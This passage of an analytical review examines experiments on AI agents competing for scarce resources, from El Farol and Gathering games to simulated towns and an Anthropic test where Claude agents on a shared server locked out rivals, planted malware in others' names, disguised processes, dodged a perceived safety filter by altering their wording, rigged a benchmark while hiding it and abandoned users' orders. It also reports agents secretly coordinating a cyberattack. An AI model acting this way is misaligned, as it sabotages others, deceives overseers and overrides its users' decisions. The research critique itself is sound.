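| 4 | 0.57 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 0.86 | 34% | 1% |

The two coins are identical at C/N = 0.5, so their overload rates cross there. Even unintelligent agents that ignore capacity and make requests half the time would therefore show much the same crossover. They would also leave many slots unused when capacity is high. Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to run identical cheap firmware, but that firmware would need the number of cars and stations as inputs.

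In the scarcest case, with one slot, the followers at level 5 won 84.2% of the time while the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. Johnson's scoring also counts an agent as winning if it holds back during an overload. Agents can have obtained the slot in at most the other 8.5% of rounds, so the followers earned nearly all their wins by holding back. At the same overload rate, an agent that never requested the slot would have won 91.5% of the time.

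Independent, self-interested agents that understood this scoring would overload the single slot in about 37% of rounds at equilibrium. Johnson's agents overloaded it far more often, but this shows little about greed, because they did not know the capacity. The experiment also doesn't show that AI agents form hostile camps by themselves, because Johnson spaced the starting dispositions evenly from 0 to 1 and wrote the rules by which agents join and leave groups. Johnson acknowledges that it is an open question whether real devices would develop anything equivalent.

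### Larger commercial models

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested models that can reason about the game. Groups of three or four agents competed for one or two slots over 30 to 100 rounds. The prompt gave them the number of players, the capacity, recent attendance and an instruction to win as often as possible. With four agents and two slots, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and the smaller ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%. If each agent had tried for a slot independently at random with a probability of one half, matching the ratio of slots to agents, they would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds. All six models are now at least a generation old.

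Mori and Johnson attribute the failures mainly to similar reasoning, which makes agents move together, but the larger models must also have made too many requests. An overload needs at least three requests, so four agents that together averaged two requests per round could overload the system at most two-thirds of the time, however closely their choices matched. The larger models overloaded it 72.5% of the time.

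The scoring rule gave the agents a reason to crowd the resource. As in Johnson's game, holding back wins only during an overload, so an agent that expects spare capacity loses by leaving a slot open. At equilibrium, four self-interested agents following the same random rule would each make a request about 65% of the time and overload the system in 57% of rounds. The smaller models did slightly better than this benchmark, and only the larger ones did worse.

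The comparison between large and small models is also shaky. Mori and Johnson varied the group size, capacity, personality instructions and method of adding randomness across their 43 runs, and they say these differences may have affected the result. Some of their figures are hard to reconcile. They place 19 of the 20 agents from the four-agent runs with large models in a cluster whose members contributed to an overload in 21% of rounds on average. But if the system overloads in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent must contribute to an overload in at least 54% of all rounds.

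Instructions made a larger difference than model size. In runs where three agents using large models shared one slot, agents told to be cautious overloaded the system in 25% of rounds. The rate was 70% for agents told to be contrarian, 81% for those told to follow trends and 89% for those told to be optimistic. Some agents requested a slot in every round and never got one. Mori and Johnson call one of their clusters "aggressive", but its members only made requests fairly often and did not harm rivals to gain.

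Conversation may reduce crowding, but it doesn't eliminate it. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) let agents talk as they moved around a simulated space. According to Mori and Johnson, the agents formed social groups, and attendance settled slightly above the bar's capacity.

### Computing power and job queues

Resources such as computing power usually degrade under pressure instead of simply filling up. In the compute-sharing experiment from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, five agents share 20 units and each can ask for between 2 and 8. If their requests add up to a total X above 20, an agent that asked for x receives

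x(20/X)².

Under this rule, if five agents each request 8 units, each receives 2. If all five start by requesting 4 and one raises its request to 8, that agent receives 5.6 units and the others fall to 2.8. Requesting 8 is the best choice whatever the others do, so in equilibrium all five request 8, which is the worst shared outcome. A quota of 4 units each would prevent this.

The experiment used three prompts. The first told agents to put their own task first, the second told them to put avoiding overload first, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. After each round, the agents learned how much the system had cut their allocations. The second and third prompts led to smaller cuts than the first, but cuts continued under all three, and some agents kept refusing to lower their requests. Self-interest predicts overuse under the first prompt. The failure under the second is more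 informative, because even agents told to put avoiding overload first did not settle on a level of use that would have kept the system running normally.

Such a race can go very far when each extra request takes almost no effort. In Anthropic's job queue, the run with 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs had about 20,500 requests per accepted job. If a queue gives each opening to the first request that arrives, an agent that asks more often than its rivals gets more openings, but no agent gains once they have all sped up. The figures measure wasted requests but not lost jobs, since Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have accepted without the excess requests.

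Websites face a real version of this problem with AI crawlers, programs that collect pages to train models or answer questions. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that bots generated about 65% of its most expensive traffic but only about 35% of page views. Bots cost more to serve because they fetch many rarely read pages, which are not stored close to users. Crawler operators have an incentive to overuse websites because the websites pay most of the cost of each extra request. This isn't evidence about how language models behave in competition, since most crawlers follow fairly simple rules.

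### Why copies make the same choice

Anthropic attributes its flooded queue partly to the tendency of similar agents to act alike, which the ability to communicate doesn't always prevent. When Anthropic asked a group of agents that could communicate to each create something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Anthropic expects less uniformity outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and run different models.

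In the extreme case, two copies of a program that uses no randomness will give the same output for the same input, so they always collide when they need to differ. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) makes the general point that identical agents with equivalent information need some source of randomness to choose differently. Thinking harder about the other agent doesn't help, because both copies reason the same way. If each concludes that the other will take slot A, both take slot B.

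*Theory of Scene* (2026) tested copies of one model that had to choose different targets. At temperature 0, the setting that removes most randomness from a model's output, they completed no episodes. Publicly naming one the leader and the other the follower made no difference.

Models in ordinary use are somewhat random and respond to incentives, but they are still much more alike than people are. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to name things such as a city or a colour. Without any reward, two copies of the same model agreed 58% of the time and two people agreed 14% of the time. When only different answers earned a reward, agreement fell to 27% for the models and 4% for people. Agreement among the models ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3 27B. Telling the models to list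 many answers and pick one at random reduced agreement.

Similarity can also cancel the advantage of a better model. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) used the minority game, a simplified El Farol game in which an odd number of agents each choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. Eleven agents ran either Gemini 3.1 Pro or the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and saw which side had won each of the last three rounds. A win added 1 point and a loss subtracted 1.

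Their model of the game predicts when the advantage should disappear. Suppose the weaker agents lean towards one side, choosing it with probability ½ + ε, and the stronger agents choose the other side with probability q. If the stronger agents make up a share s of the population, the two pulls balance when 2ε(1 − s) = (2q − 1)s, which gives

s = 2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1).

Above that share, the stronger agents make their own side the crowded one. Chong and colleagues estimated ε at 0.039 and q at 0.737, which puts the threshold at 0.14, or between one and two agents out of eleven.

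A single Pro agent scored 0.11 points per round more than the Flash-Lite agents. With two or three Pro agents, this advantage disappeared, and with six, the Pro agents scored 0.33 less than the Flash-Lite agents. When all eleven agents ran Pro, they lost 0.40 points each per round. Eleven agents choosing by fair coin flips would lose about 0.25 each, and eleven Flash-Lite agents lost 0.26. The choices of any two Pro agents had a correlation of about 0.24 in the mixed groups, while those of the Flash-Lite agents were almost uncorrelated.

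This was a pilot with one to three runs per condition, and the lone Pro agent's advantage is smaller than its standard error. The loss with six Pro agents is clearer but is weaker evidence about intelligence, because any six of the eleven agents would form a majority if they moved together. Chong and colleagues also gave every agent a private random number to use as it liked, but few choices followed it. Although the correlation between Pro agents fell in two of the three group sizes tested, their advantage didn't return.

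### When agents hold back

Other experiments found more restraint than equilibrium predicts. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, agents running Gemini Pro bid for shares of a network's capacity, and each received a share proportional to its bid. If two agents each value the whole capacity at 2, the equilibrium bid is 0.5, and each gets half the capacity for a net gain of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, the shares stay the same but each gains 0.9. Over repeated rounds, the agents moved to similarly low bids.

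However, the agents were told in their prompt that lowering bids together would benefit everyone, and were advised to bid well below the equilibrium and punish anyone who took advantage. Agents instructed to maximise their gain in the current round only converged on the equilibrium. Cooperation also failed in larger groups when agents saw only the total of all bids, which is often all that users of a crowded service can see. The network can't be overloaded in this game, because the rule always divides exactly the capacity available. The agents were saving money at the expense of whoever collects the bids, which is closer to collusion than to careful sharing of a scarce resource.

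Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* that newer models can avoid collisions. They told each model that it was playing a single round against copies of itself, with no communication. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the equilibrium benchmark in nearly every type of game. Several smaller open-weight models came close to the worst possible result when the two copies had to choose different actions. Most of the open-weight models also fell below equilibrium in two-action congestion games between teams. The researchers did not run the two stronger models in the team games because of the cost, so these models' success with one partner may not carry over to larger groups.

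None of these studies compares the same agents under scarcity and abundance when their use of a resource can damage its future supply. An early test, GovSim (2024), found that most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) added a comparison between scarcity and abundance. Four copies of GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3 drew on a shared energy reserve, each instructed to maintain its own electricity supply. They could store energy, contribute to the reserve or reduce their demand, but could not communicate or see what the others took. The researchers kept demand the same and changed only how quickly the reserve refilled.

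All three models preserved the reserve when its fastest rate of renewal could cover demand and overdrew it otherwise. With demand 20% above that rate, the reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds, and the agents later got worse service. In benchmark calculations under the same conditions, self-interested users who gave each round 95% of the weight of the one before it sustained the reserve. The agents therefore did worse than patient, self-interested users would have, even though they had no means of attacking one another. Poor information may explain part of the gap, since the calculations used the exact rule for renewal and the agents never saw how demand compared with renewal.

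## Attacks in simulated worlds with scarce resources

Agents that drain a shared reserve harm each other only as a side effect. Researchers study aggression by building simulated worlds where an agent can disable, rob or kill a rival. In most of these worlds, agents move around a grid and gather food or energy. Early versions used algorithms that learned from scratch, while recent ones use language models.

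### How reward teaches an agent to attack

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind put two agents in a game called Gathering, which became a standard test. Each agent earned 1 point per apple, and apples grew back after a fixed delay. Agents could also fire a beam at each other. Hitting a rival earned no points, but two hits removed it from the game for a while.

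After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often in worlds where apples grew back slowly or where a hit removed a rival for longer. When apples were very plentiful, the agents did not learn to attack.

The learning rule says nothing about rivals. Each agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, it moves that estimate towards

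r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ is again the weight on the next step (normally 0.99). Suppose an agent hits its rival by chance and then collects apples undisturbed. Its estimate for being alone with the apples rises first. Because the formula uses the estimate for each situation to update the one before it, the estimate for firing at a nearby rival then rises too.

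In a made-up example, an agent collects 0.1 apples per step when it shares and 0.2 when alone, and it needs 10 steps to hit its rival, during which it collects nothing. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the agent gives up about 0.96 apples during the attack. It then gains an extra 2.0 if the rival is removed for 25 steps, but only 0.44 if the rival is removed for 5. With γ at 0.9, the agent loses 0.65 and gains only 0.32, even with the longer removal. Leibo and colleagues likewise found that agents attacked more when they gave more weight to the future.

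In the hawk-dove game, fights become rarer when losing does more harm. The opposite happens in Gathering because a longer removal harms the loser more but also gives the winner more time alone with the apples.

Agents with larger neural networks also attacked more. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In their second game, where two wolves earned more by hunting together, agents with larger networks cooperated more, because cooperation was the harder strategy to learn in that game.

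Gathering is a good test of scarcity because the researchers could change the supply of apples and keep everything else the same. But they counted shots, which doesn't separate first strikes from retaliation. When both agents attacked, they took turns removing each other, and each did better than an agent that never fired back. Most of the social dilemmas the researchers found in the game were prisoner's dilemmas, so mutual attack was no worse than self-interest predicts. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) still uses Gathering, but language models write the agents' strategies.

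### Language models close to starvation

Language models bring habits from their earlier training into such worlds. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested eight models in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation of simple agents that gather sugar. An agent used 2 units of energy to move or 1 to stay put, gained 50 from each food source, and died when its energy ran out. It could also send messages, share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or "attack and kill" a neighbour to take its energy. The prompt contained no instruction to survive and no other goal.

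In the harshest test, two neighbouring agents started with 20 units each, and the map had no food. The table shows how often each model attacked or shared, and how often it attacked after the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." The last column comes from a separate test in which agents had to cross a lethal poison zone to fetch treasure.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared energy | Obeyed order to cross poison |
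|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |

The last column gives some reason to doubt Masumori and Ikegami's conclusion that language models show survival instincts. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but always obeyed the order to cross the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to cross, but it never attacked. Masumori and Ikegami also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, although GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

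The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model. A model that attacks a quarter of the time would have an 18% chance of never attacking in six trials. The "game" sentence seems to have cut GPT-4o's attacks from five trials to one, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time. The researchers did not run the same two-agent test with food available, so we can't tell whether scarcity caused the attacks. Newer models have since replaced all eight models tested.

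*Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies* (Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment with GPT-4o mini. Fifty agents gathered sugar for up to 200 steps, with the average supply set at one of six levels. If an agent attacked a neighbour, the one with more sugar nearly always won and took everything, and the loser died. Agents did not know how fights were decided and could not see how much sugar their neighbours had.

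GPT-4o mini never attacked in the starvation test, but here it attacked on 1.2% of the 376,419 occasions when a neighbour was within reach. The rate was about 2.6% when the attacker had over 100 more units of sugar than its neighbour, 0.8% when it had slightly less, and 1.5% when it had over 100 less. Moroni and colleagues suggest that agents somehow estimate their neighbours' strength, and that the poorest attack out of desperation. But agents know their own reserves, so the higher rate against poorer neighbours could also arise if agents attack more readily when they are rich, since a rich agent will usually be richer than its target.

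The agents modestly preferred profitable attacks. Attacking offered a better expected return than foraging on 45.6% of all occasions, and 53.6% of attacks took place on those occasions.

Attacks made up 4–5% of decisions when sugar was scarcest and 2–3% when it was most plentiful. This is some evidence that scarcity encourages attacks, although the figures don't adjust for how often agents met. The prompt also told agents that genetic differences make them more aggressive towards each other, which may have led them to consider fighting in every decision. The size of those differences had almost no effect on whom they attacked.

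### More aggression when food is plentiful

The agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) all ran a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and lived for up to 100 steps. They could take energy from neighbours and leave written notes for others. Claude models read the logs and tagged behaviours. In contrast to the previous result, aggression in the group logs was most common in the version with abundant food, at 0.33 tags per group after adjusting for group size. In the logs of individual agents, it was most common in a version with scarce food and unreadable notes (0.12 tags per agent), followed by the abundant version (0.093).

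Agents in the abundant version also remembered the last 20 steps instead of one. But memory alone does not explain the result, because a version with scarce food and the same long memory produced less aggression. A more serious problem is that agents met more often when food was abundant, which gave them more chances to attack. Counting attacks per encounter, as Moroni and colleagues did, would separate the agents' willingness to attack from their opportunities to do so. Each version was also run only five times.

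*TerraLingua* attributes the aggression to lower survival pressure, which left agents free to defend territory instead of cooperating. The reward for attacking may also matter. In Gathering, the attacker gains exclusive access to future apples, which is worth little when apples are plentiful. In TerraLingua, the attacker takes energy the victim has already stored, and well-fed neighbours have more to steal. Scarcity makes each unit more valuable but leaves less to take, so it could raise or lower the attack rate. The claim that scarcity causes attacks is therefore too broad, even for simulations.

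In one exchange in TerraLingua, an agent repeatedly took energy from a neighbour. The neighbour took some back in what it called self-defence and warned that it would defend itself again. The first agent then recorded their mutual thefts and moved away to avoid conflict. The retaliation seems to have stopped the conflict, although *TerraLingua* describes the exchange as an escalation.

### Threats and rivalry without a shortage

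If scarcity does lead to attacks, it may be because agents treat a shortage as a threat. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tested the link between threat and hostility by changing a model's internal activity. They recorded this activity while the model responded to encounters with another group, under instructions to be either hostile or not, and used the average difference between the two conditions as a "hostility" pattern. Adding this pattern to the model's activity during new encounters raised the average hostility of its responses from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale, while subtracting it lowered the average to 1.40.

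This shows that the pattern can cause hostile responses, which is unsurprising because the researchers extracted it from responses they had asked to be hostile. Patterns extracted from statements about threats are a better test. Adding these also increased hostility, but by only 0.55 to 0.78 standard deviations, compared with 5.2 for the hostility pattern.

The same researchers put 25 agents in a virtual town, divided them into two groups and kept adding statements about how threatened the agents felt to their prompts. Agents committed more hostile acts when the statements concerned safety and resources than when they concerned values and traditions. Hostility peaked early and then declined rather than escalating, and it tended to be lower after friendly contact between the groups.

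However, the agents never faced a real shortage, and the statements combined physical danger with competition for resources. The researchers also chose Mistral models because popular assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude suppress hostility. The study provides evidence that feeling threatened makes those models act with hostility, but it does not test whether scarcity makes an agent feel threatened.

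Competition can change agents' behaviour even when there are no resources to gather. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 debate each other. In the competitive version, they told the models that only one could win and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". Another model scored the debates for flattery, inflammatory language, boasting and personal attacks. The combined score rose from 0.27 to 1.18 on persuasive essays, but only from 0.07 to 0.19 on questions with a correct answer. The essays' factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26.

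Most of the increase came from boasting, which isn't aggression unless it harms a rival. The agents came closer to aggression when they voted on whose proposal was worst. As rounds passed and the group eliminated members, the remaining agents increasingly criticised others to save themselves. A neutral judge that commented on the quality of each proposal reduced the overall score for essays from 1.18 to 0.71. The prompt introduced a single winner and the threat of removal together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered.

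### Violence and collapse in a simulated town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models over a longer period. It ran five copies of a town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four towns used a single model and the fifth used a mixture. The agents could punch each other, steal computing credits and burn buildings, although the rules prohibited all three. Agents died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them.

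Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no crimes, and all ten survived. All ten Gemini 3 Flash agents also survived, although ForkLog reports 683 incidents. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the Grok 4.1 Fast agents committed 180 crimes and died out within four days. The GPT-5 mini agents also all died, but they committed very few crimes, so a town's collapse is not in itself evidence of fighting.

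The models behaved very differently under identical rules and starting conditions. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say that the overall pattern held, although they report figures from only one run of each. They did not vary the scarcity of resources, so the results are better evidence about the models than about the effects of scarcity. Agents running the same model also behaved differently in the mixed town than in a town where every agent ran that model. According to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), reporting a crime had no effect and no crime led to punishment, so the agents had little reason to fear consequences.

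### Does the action menu invite attacks?

All the worlds with physical attacks include harm among the actions offered to agents. Masumori and Ikegami's agents filled in a form each turn with a line for naming a victim. In the experiment by Moroni and colleagues, attacking was one of only four actions. An agent may attack for the same reason a chess player captures a piece, because the game allows it. Masumori and Ikegami got similar results when they replaced "attack and kill" with "attack", but this tests the wording of the option, not the effect of offering it.

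The attacks may also come partly from stories in the training data. Stories about two starving characters, one of whom can kill the other, are common, and a language model may simply be continuing one. The "game" sentence changed how some models behaved, which fits this explanation, but with so few trials the evidence is weak. *Survival Games*, in which two humans and a robot run by a language model compete for food, also found that prompts strongly changed how often the model behaved unethically. Masumori and Ikegami agree that survival behaviour comes from human writing, but they think models have absorbed it as a general way of making decisions. If they are right, it could affect agents doing unrelated tasks, such as booking meetings, whereas models that are only continuing a plot may show it only in situations that resemble the story.

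A menu that includes attacks may help to explain why attacks happen at all, but not why models with the same menu behave differently. Five of Masumori and Ikegami's eight models never attacked, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no crimes in a town with many opportunities for crime. Agents can also do harm without a labelled attack option, as the agents in ClashBench did when they interfered with existing tasks through ordinary tools.

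These results are also hard to apply to deployed agents because most agents in these worlds can die and have no owner. A booking agent that finds no free slot only fails its task, and its owner may be liable for any damage it does.

A better experiment would separately vary the supply of resources and whether a successful attack wins any, and the agents would know whether it does. If they attacked just as often when they could win nothing, the menu or the story would be the more likely cause. If they attacked more under scarcity, but only when attacks could win resources, that would be much better evidence that scarcity matters. The harmful action should also be something agents can work out from ordinary tools, without a label that suggests it.

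Researchers should record who struck first and count attacks per encounter. They would also need far more runs, because an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the attack rate from 10% to 20% requires about 200 independent trials in each condition. Agents in the same world affect one another, so their encounters do not count as independent trials.

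## Agents with conflicting orders on one computer system

In most simulated worlds, agents pick "attack" from a list of actions. In an Anthropic experiment published in August 2026, agents instead had only the ordinary tools of a software engineer and had to think of any sabotage themselves. Their rivals could also retaliate, unlike those in the existing ClashBench tasks, so a conflict could escalate.

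Each run used three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). All three had orders to migrate the same backend, the part of a service that runs on a server, from Python to another programming language. The backend ran on a fourth machine that all three could reach. Each agent had a different target language, so at most one could carry out its orders in full. None knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and each model had 120 runs.

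### From interference to sabotage

The agents first saw one another's actions as unexplained interference with their work. All the models tested quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They began protecting their own versions, then sabotaging the others. Agents locked rivals' accounts, ran programs that repeatedly found and stopped rivals' processes, and planted malicious code that appeared to belong to another agent. Anthropic describes the sabotage as increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its Rust version as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone.

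When an agent first concluded that the others were hostile, it was wrong, because each rival was only following its own orders. Acting on the belief made it true, because an agent that locks a rival's account gives that rival its first real evidence of an enemy. In Schelling's example, a householder and a burglar may shoot because each fears that the other is about to attack, whereas these agents misread something that had already happened.

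Retaliation can keep the peace only if agents can tell an attack from an accident. Suppose two agents attack only when attacked, but in each round there is a 1% chance that one of them mistakes an accident for an attack. They have a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of still being at peace after 100 rounds. Peace was harder to keep among Anthropic's three agents, because they were all rewriting one backend and were bound to interfere with one another repeatedly.

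Some suspicion was reasonable, because an unknown account that alters a live server might belong to an intruder, and a human engineer might lock it too. Planting code in another agent's name is much harder to defend as a precaution. Shared systems also fail for ordinary technical reasons. *Fleet Interference* (kody-w, 2026) describes sharing a disk with several AI agents and finding that edits kept "not taking" because different tools interpreted the location of the same folder differently, so a test went on reading old files. An agent would lose little time by checking for such causes or leaving a message asking who else was working on the server.

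These models may misread evidence more generally. In a review of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found biased reasoning by Mythos 5 in one case and could not identify a single root cause. It also found such reasoning had become less common across its released models, and suggests this is because of changes in training.

### How the runs ended

Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and in a truce if all three agreed to a resolution, such as standing down. The fourth group was the runs that never reached a settlement.

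Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable model when it came out in June 2026, reached a truce in 98% of its runs, or about 118 of 120. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours.

Agents that made peace had usually realized that the others had conflicting orders rather than hostile aims. Many left apologies in shared files or in the notes attached to their code changes, removed their malicious programs, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and that it had behaved badly by running a hidden program.

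The four groups describe how runs ended and don't measure the damage the agents did first, so a truce did not always mean that the agents had shown restraint. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by locking out its rivals, and the agents later reversed the lockout and made peace. One Mythos Preview agent reasoned that revoking the others' access would be very aggressive and might harm real colleagues, but weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the service unusable. Locking out its rivals also lets an agent investigate without losing more work, which may be why truces sometimes followed lockouts. The owner of the server would still regard the lockout as an incident.

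### Are stronger models more cooperative?

Anthropic concludes that cooperativeness is separate from other capabilities. Its main evidence is that the Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace, and that a more skilled model can also use force sooner. Yet the two models with the worst record were also older and weaker, and Mythos 5 had by far the most truces among the figures reported. The experiment therefore better supports a more modest claim, that greater capability doesn't guarantee cooperation.

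Anthropic attributes the poor results of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to a recurring failure to consider the goals of others. This explanation blurs the distinction between intelligence and disposition. Foreseeing how a rival will react depends at least partly on intelligence, but deciding to stop and ask a human depends more on disposition, which a clever agent could lack.

The same two models also had trouble working together when they shared a goal. In another of the company's experiments, groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. In the groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few of either made it into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most of these clashes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared work and had a high rate of accepted changes.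 Working apart would not have helped the agents in the conflict over languages, because there was only one backend to migrate.

Good results in one kind of conflict do not show that a model is restrained in general. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 occasionally took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 did. In some cases, measurements of the model's internal activity indicated that it represented the action as a transgression while carrying it out.

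### Truces that set aside users' instructions

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict by agreeing to compare the performance of the versions in each language and keep the fastest. The Rust agent proposed measures that looked neutral but would probably favour Rust, and it reminded itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". When Rust won, the Go and TypeScript agents conceded and gave up the migrations their users had ordered.

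Self-interest is enough to explain why the likely losers took part. In the contests of endurance described earlier, continuing to fight brings no gain on average, so even a small chance of winning a contest that takes little effort is better. Self-interest doesn't explain as well why they honoured the result, since they could have gone back to sabotage. Keeping their word was cooperative and spared the service further damage.

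But the choice of language the agents were bargaining over belonged to their users. A user who orders a migration presumably does not want malware on the server, so an agent can reasonably assume an unstated limit on force. It is much less reasonable for the agent to assume it may accept another language. The fastest version may be the wrong choice if nobody on the staff can maintain Rust, and a performance test would not reveal this. The agents that conceded also agreed to a test without knowing that the agent proposing it had picked measures that favoured its own side.

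Settling the conflict by a contest was better than sabotage but worse than stopping to ask a human, which left the decision to people with the authority to make it. A delay of a few hours matters little in a migration, but in an emergency an agent might have to accept a temporary settlement. It should then tell its user immediately what it has given up, while the choice is still easy to reverse.

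The agents reached an agreement in 98% of Mythos 5 runs, but this figure counts contests as truces. The share of runs in which they served all three users well must therefore be lower, though Anthropic does not report how many contests there were.

### What the design leaves open

As in ClashBench, every run had a built-in conflict, so the results do not show how often conflicts arise. The experiment also had no comparison runs in which the agents had compatible orders or knew about one another from the start, so it is unclear how much of the sabotage was due to surprise. A warning that two colleagues were working on the same backend might have prevented much of it.

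Sharing a system does not by itself make agents fight. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that used a shared database to reproduce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. These agents had a common goal, a newer model and several layers of safety controls, so this case does not show which of these prevented conflict.

All the models came from one developer, and every run used three copies of the same model. In ClashBench, models from several developers interfered deliberately, which suggests that at least this first step is not unique to Claude. Copies of one model may also make peace more easily than different models would, because an argument that persuades one copy is likely to persuade the others. Stastny and colleagues showed how agents with different ideas of fairness can fail to agree, and a mix of models might have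 the same problem.

The agents also had very broad permissions. The Mythos Preview agent that considered revoking its rivals' access first noted that it had full control of the machine. Without that control, an agent would have had to break into the system before it could lock out a rival.

Even so, broad permissions do not give agents a reason to fight. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents unrestricted use of the command line, in some cases with administrator rights, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks in February 2026. Some agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and others on Kimi K2.5. They obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and carried out destructive commands, but the paper's summary does not list sabotage between agents. One agent reset its own email account, and lost access to it, to protect a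 researcher's secret, after the researcher had pressed for the deletion and twice approved the reset. The agents seldom acted without a human prompt, so they also had fewer chances to clash.

Mythos 5 may have been more peaceful because it suspected it was being tested. According to Anthropic, it was somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that possibility. In other tests, researchers altered its internal activity to reduce such suspicions, and its behaviour did not change dramatically, so suspicion is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

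### Comparable incidents in real use

A behaviour seen in real use inspired the August experiment, and the system card for Mythos 5 describes a very similar incident. Some agents had to solve mathematics problems, and a fault in the software that launched them sometimes put several in the same working folder, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests to an online service. Many stopped one another's processes and tried to protect their own. They gave processes misleading names, launched decoys and ran background programs to remove duplicates.

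The agents' orders did not require them to fight, because each could solve its problem without preventing another from solving a different one. In that respect, the incident is stronger evidence than the experiment that sharing resources can lead to aggression. The agents also misjudged the cause of their trouble in a different way. Some concluded that a safety filter was stopping them whenever it found forbidden words in their reasoning, and decided to disguise their vocabulary. An agent that blames a filter has no reason to look for another agent to negotiate with, which may help explain why the model that nearly always made peace in August fought in this incident.

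Anthropic calls such fights very rare. It found this one instance while monitoring most of its internal use of the model, including tests and ordinary work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists no fights between agents among the problems that monitoring found. However, a Claude model that reviewed a draft of the card pointed out that the company's automated behaviour tests covered few situations with several agents, and the company said it planned to add more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, puts its multi-agent tests in the capabilities chapter and has no section on agents with conflicting orders.

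In the best-known recent incidents with more than one agent, the agents cooperated too much. Anderson describes how OpenAI agents, during a test of their security skills, set up a hidden message board and used it to coordinate a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that copies of Mythos 5 in separate test runs had coordinated through public code repositories. OpenAI believes that its agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work under an agent in charge. Deferring readily could also help agents end a conflict over a server, but it would make them quicker to abandon their users' orders. Anderson warns that training agents to resist pressure from others may instead tie them more tightly to their current goal and make them harder for people to correct.

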